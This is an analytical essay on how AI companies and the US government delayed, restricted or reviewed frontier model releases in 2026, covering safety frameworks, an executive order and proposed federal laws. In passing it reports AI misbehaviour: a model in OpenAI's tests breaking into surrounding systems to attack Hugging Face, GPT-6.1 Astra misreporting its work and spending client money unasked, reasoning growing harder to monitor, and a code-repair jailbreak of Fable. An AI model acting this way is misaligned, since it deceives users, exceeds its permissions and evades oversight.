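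Other explanations are possible. A restricted release needs less computing power, and a model too dangerous for ordinary customers attracts a lot of attention. A shortage of chips could explain why Anthropic admitted few customers, but not why the June version was safer. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic wanted publicity or feared lawsuits over an attack that a customer carried out with Mythos.

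The Astra delay cost OpenAI some weeks of sales, and the limits on the model's advanced cyber features continued after launch. These limits were expensive because OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). But the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure, likely among the most valuable customers for these features, could use them from the start.

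It is not clear that any rival gained much from OpenAI's delay. Anthropic had paused some of its own training that summer, so OpenAI lost less ground to Anthropic than it would have by slowing down alone. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* noted that Astra came out in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google. That timing is consistent with competitive pressure to end the delay, but OpenAI says it released the model because the safeguards were ready.

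Legal risk and government pressure could each explain part of the Astra delay. OpenAI announced the slowdown less than three weeks after discovering its role in the attack on Hugging Face, and releasing a more capable hacking model so soon would have looked reckless in court. A spokesperson told Forlini that part of the delay came from the general pause after the attack. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", which was designing a process for reviewing models before release.

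The delay coincided with improvements in safety. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks and how much from earlier work on the model. It released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, a problem it says it is still investigating.

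### GPT-6.1 Astra

A company loses more by cancelling a finished model than by postponing it, because it gives up what the model would have earned and may never recover the cost of training it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model it could have promoted as an improvement, since Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks by itself.

The agent's faults, however, would have hurt customers first. An agent that lies about what it has done, or spends a client's money without asking, is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it. OpenAI would not have had that reason if the agent had worked perfectly for its buyers and endangered only other people. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop one when the harm falls only on outsiders.

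OpenAI had other products to sell in the meantime. According to the changelog in its Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026), the company added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and an always-on agent called dots on 29 September, the day after the cancellation became public. If GPT-6.2 Astra arrived only a month or so after the planned launch of 6.1, customers had little time to leave.

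OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so a wish for publicity is not an obvious explanation. It is harder to tell whether government pressure played a part. The heads of the leading companies signed the White House accord the next day, and launching a deceptive model soon afterwards would have been embarrassing.

### Anthropic's postponed training

In the essay, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead. The actual loss should be smaller. Rojas notes that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

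Anthropic is also giving up staff time. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Nolan. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is now moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior leaders in developing more capable models. Good publicity alone seems unlikely to explain moving so many staff.

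The delay is also harder to check than a postponed launch, because outsiders cannot see when a company starts a training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the gap on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. A delay caused by late chip deliveries would look the same from outside. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's embedded staff could also tell the public whether the pause was real, if Anthropic let them.

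Amodei says no incident caused the delay, which distinguishes it from the summer pauses. He announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the announcement itself could not have reduced the amount the company raised. It did support the case for legislation he made in the same essay. He writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

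The Mythos restriction and the postponed training are the strongest evidence that companies are willing to sacrifice profit for security, although neither is conclusive. Together with the Astra delay, they show that companies don't always launch as soon as they can. All of the delays may still have been shorter than the public would have wanted.

### How safety frameworks work

If delaying a release depends on an executive's judgement, the company may not delay the next one. Safety frameworks are meant to make caution more predictable. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests each model for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model has it. For example, OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

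METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. Nine of them described conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The count included an Anthropic policy that the company replaced two months later.

| Framework | Capabilities it covers | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
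| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Include help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | Its own plans for each capability, published risk reports, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release at the "high" level, and during development as well at the "critical" level |
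| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Misuse, including cyberattacks; automated AI research; misaligned models | Safeguards at each "critical capability level", with conditions for halting release and development |

OpenAI's wording is the firmest of the three. OpenAI says it does not deploy models at the high level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized", though the company itself decides what counts as sufficient. The rule still had an effect in August, when Astra's possible critical rating required safeguards during development and OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new standard.

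Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from its recommendations for all AI companies. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends security close to RAND's SL4, strong enough to stop most operations by state hackers. Its own plans for such AI include ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development, but it does not promise to reach SL4. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

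### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI wrote in its current framework, introduced in April 2025, that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that this had happened, and the conditions described earlier would also apply. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

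Anthropic previously had a stricter policy, which it described in May 2025 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It now says the commitment applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". On 24 February 2026 it announced that it would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it "lacks a significant lead over a competitor", in The Edge Singapore's words. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

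Anthropic's current policy also includes commitments that apply only if it is confident that its main rivals are following its industry-wide recommendations too. Anthropic therefore promises to be careful if its rivals are equally careful or far behind. Neither condition holds when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners.

OpenAI's exception depends on a rival releasing a dangerous system, which outsiders can usually see, while Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its own estimate of its lead. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei writes, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

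### Should a promise depend on rivals?

Suppose three companies each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases one first. If one breaks its promise, the other two no longer have to keep theirs. The least careful company then decides when all three may launch, and the promises fail when the public most needs them. A company may also launch before any rival has broken its promise, because it can persuade itself that one is about to.

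One argument for conditional promises is that holding back a model prevents much less damage if attackers can already use a rival's equally dangerous one. An unconditional promise may also let a careless company take the lead and gain the revenue and influence that come with it. Anthropic adds that a company loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models if it falls behind.

The strength of this case depends on how much of its lead a company would lose by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests, for illustration, an 80% chance that things go well if a careful company builds the most powerful AI and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the careful company has a 70% chance of staying ahead, the overall chance that things go well is 74%. A delay that raised the careful company's own odds from 80% to 82% would improve the overall chance only if the company's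 chance of staying ahead remained above about 64%.

- If the delay cuts its chance of staying ahead to 55%, the overall chance falls to 72%.
- If it cuts that chance only to 65%, the overall chance rises slightly, to 74.3%.

With these numbers, waiting unilaterally is worthwhile if it lowers the company's chance of staying ahead by less than about six percentage points. A short delay may meet this condition even if a long one does not, so a company could have good reason to reject an open-ended unilateral pause and still spend a few extra weeks on tests.

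The calculation also assumes that the company knows it is more careful than its competitors. Several companies can believe this about themselves, and each can then use the others as a reason to continue. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the difference between 80% and 60% is too large, and the public loses less when a careful company falls behind.

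Anthropic could reduce the problem by promising a minimum delay whatever its rivals do, and a longer one if they match it. Its new waiting period is a little like such a promise. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require more than 60 days, so the wait Anthropic is willing to accept alone is less than a quarter of the one it would accept if the same rule bound everyone.

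That difference is good evidence for the argument about incentives, because the same people, judging the same danger, choose a longer wait when they would lose less by waiting. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, and because a law would also cover less careful companies and so might need a larger margin.

### How the promises have held up

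Companies can weaken a promise before it takes effect. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, according to the version history of its policy. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have corrected an unrealistic target, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

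Anthropic's models were also nearing a threshold in its policy when it replaced the whole policy in February 2026. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do certain AI research work. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about the risks of misalignment, but not necessarily to pause.

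Many outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now considered companies' safety promises worthless, and that many expected Anthropic to make an effort but do little that would interfere with its business plans. The later delays count against that prediction. Anthropic clarified on 2 April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it restricted Mythos the same month.

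Constantin reports that in November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under its 2025 policy, the company could have continued training such models only if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It might have argued that they did, since it rated the catastrophic risk from its July models as low. Under the present policy, it postponed one training run and will decide in January whether it has made enough progress.

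OpenAI's record with its written rule is better, though shorter. It slowed Astra when the framework required it to, and in its announcements it justified the release by the strength of the safeguards, without invoking the clause about rivals. But no competitor pulled far ahead while OpenAI waited.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei now asks for something similar, a law that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is close to the promise Anthropic gave up in February, except that the law would also apply to its rivals.

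## Governments as reviewers, customers and rivals

Amodei asks for a law because he does not think companies can police themselves. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. A government can bind every company, and it loses no sales when a model is late. But its own interests affect which models it delays and for how long.

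### How a government's interest differs from the public's

The public interest includes everyone's gains and losses from a release, including those of people abroad. A government's interest is what its leaders and agencies gain or lose, such as votes, military strength or blame for an attack. The two often coincide. When hospitals are hacked, for example, the public is harmed and leaders may lose votes.

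In the example at the start, waiting four weeks would prevent $120 million of expected damage and cost the company and its customers $60 million. Suppose 60% of the damage would fall on other countries, while the company and all its customers are in the home country. A government that counted only its own citizens would see $48 million of damage prevented at a cost of $60 million, so it would want the launch today, as the company does.

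A government can also be too cautious. An agency that voters blame for attacks but never for late products would ignore the cost of delay, so it would hold the model back even if waiting prevented only $1 million of damage.

In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order on reviewing AI models because it might slow American companies down. But three weeks later, his administration forced one of those companies to take its two newest models offline.

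### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For a developer that takes part, the process runs as follows:

1. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests, whether the model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".
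2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.
4. The developer releases the model to the public.

The 30 days cover only the second step. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

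The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to work out the details. The order required them to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, but did not put NIST in charge, even though CAISI already had testing agreements with developers.

The classified tests measure only cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biological weapons or models that escape their developer's control. Misreporting its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra tends to do, would not by itself make a model a covered model.

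The government can use its early access for defence as well as for testing. As binarybreakaway (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, officials would use the new models to look for flaws in federal systems and critical infrastructure. If the government gets the full thirty days of early access, it will have about 21 working days, slightly more than the European norm for testing a model.

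Companies can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but creates no penalty for a company whose model they use. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests taking part may still be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials.

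Mondaq reports that officials at one point considered a 90-day review. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but held back, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and his adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump feared the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

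It is less clear what the callers achieved. Mitchell describes the May version as broader than the signed order, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. If Lennett is right, officials had probably dropped the 90 days before May, and the calls gained the industry little more than a 12-day delay.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership in AI among the order's aims. The order has no rule for when the two conflict, so officials have to decide case by case.

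### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, after restricting the original Mythos for two months, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline to comply, according to an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). An online service cannot exclude foreigners without checking every user's identity, so the directive in effect banned everyone.

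The department used export controls rather than the executive order, which gave it no power to block a model. Export controls normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Officials said they acted because someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that the officials learned of it from Amazon and then called Amodei. They complained that he did not take the problem seriously enough, while he tried to explain why he saw no need to withdraw the model.

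The jailbreak was simple. Fable refused requests to hack a server, but if a user gave it a program's code and asked it to fix the code, Fable would find the flaws in order to repair them. The user could then work out how to exploit a flaw in unrepaired copies of the program. The administration said Fable could return when Anthropic had fixed this. Mowshowitz thinks no fix is possible, because a model that can write secure code has to be able to recognise insecure code. In his view, Anthropic could only make Fable worse at programming or stop trying to block such requests.

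Amazon's part in the affair is hard to explain as rivalry, because Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer and stood to lose from a shutdown. It studied Fable and passed on what it found, as a responsible tester should, and Mowshowitz does not report that it asked for a ban.

This was mainly a disagreement about the risk. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses as Fable in the demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. Both sides could have tested this by giving each model to a similar team of hackers and counting successful attacks. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

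Incentives probably made the disagreement harder to settle. Anthropic lost sales every day, which gave it a reason to think the jailbreak harmless. Officials who had ignored a warning would have been blamed for any attack that followed. The form of the ban also suggests that the government had an interest beyond public safety, because an American criminal can do as much damage with a model as a foreign criminal can. The government may have wanted to keep a powerful tool in American hands, though export controls may have been the quickest legal means available.

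On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it was less powerful. This is understandable because officials can check a short list of organisations much more easily than millions of ordinary users.

### Customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI accepted government limits on GPT-5.6 before launching it. On 24 June Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would approve access "customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. She describes it as the first time the American government had asked a US AI company to restrict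 a model before its launch.

Two days later OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers, whom it did not name. It said that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own danger threshold. OpenAI also acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in stages. But the company did not want government approval of customers to become the "long-term default", and it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

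The two sides were fairly close on the facts, since both thought the uncertainty justified a gradual release. They disagreed about who should choose the customers and for how long. This case was more of an incentive conflict than the Fable dispute was, because OpenAI lost sales during a delay, while the officials lost nothing by taking longer. That does not mean OpenAI wanted to launch too soon, since the officials had little reason to consider the customers who went without access.

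OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree. Although the order made participation voluntary, refusing would have been risky because the request reached OpenAI's staff 12 days after the government had shut down its main rival's new models.

Sol's minor role in the attack on Hugging Face that July partly supports the officials' caution about the model's abilities. But the attack began in OpenAI's own tests, so no list of approved customers could have prevented it.

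### Staying ahead of China

Under the order, American cybersecurity policy should enhance "global AI dominance." An official who gives that aim enough weight will oppose almost any delay, arguing that China will use the time to catch up.

The argument is weaker against reviews before release than against limits on training. During a 30-day review, a company loses a month of sales and of learning from customers, but it can keep working on its next model. The review may even help preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation can't start until they have access. Releasing a model a month later would also delay the copy by a month.

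Amodei wants limits on training even though they slow research, and he hopes to offset the delay by slowing China down. According to Stanton, Amodei would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect model weights better and crack down on copying. If the American lead were nine months and the limits delayed American companies by three, these controls would have to delay Chinese companies by three months to preserve the lead. The controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them.

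Two governments may also face an assurance problem, where each would slow down if it could see the other doing so. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took alongside a state visit in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps each side learn about accidents, but neither can use it to confirm that the other tests its models properly.

### The Pentagon as a customer

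Governments also buy AI. A defence ministry wants the best model early and with few restrictions, while a reviewer in the same government may want to hold it back. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that technology companies were proposing ways to keep their federal contracts going while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures. A company that depends on such contracts will find it harder to refuse a request it thinks is mistaken, and agencies will be slower to block a model they rely on.

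Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic insisted that it not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, accusing the government of violating its constitutional rights. OpenAI signed the kind of deal Anthropic had resisted, according to techyes, which carries The Verge's interview with Senator Adam Schiff. Schiff said most Americans agreed with Anthropic's policies.

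In this incentive conflict, the company wanted the stricter limit. The dispute was over which uses to allow, so testing Claude's capabilities would not have settled it. Anthropic had a commercial incentive to give in, particularly since a rival was willing to take the contract. It may have gained some goodwill among employees and the public, but it could not have counted on that to make up for losing a large customer and fighting publicly with the government.

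The government's best argument is that elected officials and courts should decide how an army fights, rather than one of its suppliers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for laws that would make autonomous weapons accountable to courts, legislation and senior human officers. He thinks existing law does not fully protect citizens against the misuse of powerful AI. Until new laws exist, contract terms may be one of the few limits available, but they are fragile because the government can turn to another supplier.

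The dispute also affects how far companies can trust the review. The NSA is part of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, so the department that clashed with Anthropic over a contract also decides which of Anthropic's models need special treatment. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced the shutdown of Fable, but Anthropic has reason to worry about such influence.

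### Secret software flaws

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. American agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. The NSA, which uses such flaws, also runs its secretariat.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and a month later attackers used the tool in the WannaCry program, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

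AI makes it more dangerous for a government to keep a software flaw secret, because others are more likely to find the same flaw. Suppose a secret flaw is worth $10 million a month to an intelligence agency, and attackers who found it would do $200 million of damage. If they have a 2% chance of finding it each month, the expected damage is $4 million a month and secrecy looks worthwhile. If AI raises the chance to 10%, the expected damage is $20 million and the agency should tell the maker. Above 5%, secrecy does the public more harm than good. But an agency that does not pay for the damage may keep the flaw secret in both cases. Three models reportedly found the same weaknesses in the Fable demonstration, which suggests that flaws like those no longer stay secret for long.

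The June order lets the NSA examine a covered model before any outside partner has it, which gives the agency a new source of software flaws. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and confirm flaws in software and organise their repair, but it does not require the NSA to hand over what it finds during a review. Because the order allows for conditions on how the government uses a model, a developer could ask officials to promise to report each flaw to the software's maker by a fixed date, though a developer that also wants government contracts may be reluctant to ask.

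### Who tests first

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Politico reporting that Kelly (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Kelly connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. He adds that Anthropic had declined for the second time that month to submit a model to UK AISI.

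A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", and that the developers were American companies. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the reason was also that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

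That second reason makes sense while a model is secret. It is less convincing once customers can buy it, although testers often receive versions with fewer safeguards. The request seems to reflect an incentive conflict between two governments more than a disagreement about the risk. The American government gains by seeing a new capability first, while British hospitals and banks face some of the danger if testers miss something.

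A second team also finds faults that the first one misses. If two teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, losing one team raises the risk of missing the flaw from 16% to 40%. The loss is smaller if the British tests are only delayed. But if a company has a fixed launch date and must finish the American review first, it may have no time left for a British one.

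UK AISI kept some access. It had already tested GPT-6 Astra, and in December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic introduced in November. British testers were therefore working with at least one of the newest American models again by the end of the year, but their access still depended on the goodwill of the companies and the US government.

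### Objections to government review

Critics of the June restrictions worried about favouritism. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." In August the government shared an outline of its voluntary framework with a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked it to publish them, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Without knowing the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat friendly and hostile companies alike.

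Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a company could train its model to score low on them. That doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish its deadlines, its reasons for restricting a model and a way to appeal. To address favouritism, Amodei proposes letting the government block models only for a few named dangers, with safeguards against political or arbitrary decisions.

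Delay can also hurt defenders. A model that finds flaws helps the people who repair software as well as those who attack it, and the Fable shutdown took one away from both groups. A staged release gives a head start only to defenders on the approved list. Suppose the approved organisations maintain 40% of the software in which a new model can find serious flaws. Even if they repair all of their software in 30 days, the other 60% will be as vulnerable on launch day as if there had been no review. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The review would protect more people if the makers of widely used free software were on the list too.

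Governments may also lack the staff to test properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal to make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

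If a full evaluation takes 20 working days and CAISI has enough staff for two at a time, it can complete about 26 a year. If five companies each release a covered model every two months, they will release 30 a year, so at least four will launch without a complete evaluation. In practice, launches come in clusters, as they did in September 2026, so the shortfall would be larger.

A shortage of testers therefore leads to the release of untested models if companies may launch at the deadline, and to long delays if they must wait. Such delays would let officials give their favourites a valuable advantage by testing their models first. Hiring more testers helps in both cases. The institute observes that there are only about five frontier developers, and that a government team might assess them faster than a private assessment industry that would have to start from nothing.

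### Proposals for a federal law

A law that set the rules in advance could address some of these objections. By the end of 2026, American lawmakers and companies had proposed several versions.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2026) | CAISI, with private assessors | Compulsory evaluation, but CAISI could not block a release |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Independent evaluators engaged by the developer | The government could block or delay a model that poses catastrophic risks |
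| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Independent auditors who meet federal requirements | Compulsory audits, risk assessments and incident reports; overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill (October 2026) | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Only a court could block a model, and only for an imminent catastrophe; overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Government agencies or organisations they license | The government could block releases, training and internal use; speed limits on development |

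The FRONTIER Act is the main bill in the House. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan published in June (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to the legal research group LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan said Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to join him. The act's requirements depend on the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

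Overriding state laws removes a safeguard if the federal government shares the companies' wish for speed. States have less at stake in the rivalry with China, and California's lawsuit over Hugging Face shows that they will act against a large developer. A single national rule is easier for companies to follow, but that safeguard is lost unless the rule is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.

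Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress set a much higher bar for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

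Under the leaked draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft would not require the court to consider the harm of allowing the release. The evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves, so some might win clients by offering cheap, lenient audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

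Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that Fable threatened an imminent catastrophe, even though it found the same flaws as its predecessors. The department would probably have failed, which would have been a good result if Stamos is right about the evidence. But the same rule would make it hard to stop a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because evidence of a billion-dollar risk may not exist until the damage has begun.

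The draft may reflect an incentive conflict, in which a company publicly asks for strict rules but privately seeks weak ones. It may also have been self-defence by a company that the government had blacklisted and then shut down within a few months. Hashim thinks it was self-defence, and that Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its safety concerns as a result. Anthropic described the draft as the policies it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, it promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

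Amodei's five principles of November are much stricter than the draft:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
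4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first two principles overlap with the FRONTIER Act's risk assessments, audits and incident reports. The power to stop training and internal use addresses a weakness of the June order, which focuses on the weeks before release. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but doesn't require a court's permission. He has published principles but no bill text, and the October draft showed how much can change when principles are turned into a bill.

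In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune are preparing their own bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. In October, the financial news feed Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If the report is correct, a company that calls for legislation helped to delay it, though Anthropic may have been holding out for a better bill.

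Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that AI will be a top priority. Trump can veto what they pass, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the threat of a veto as a chance to pass lighter rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Congress was unlikely to find enough votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.
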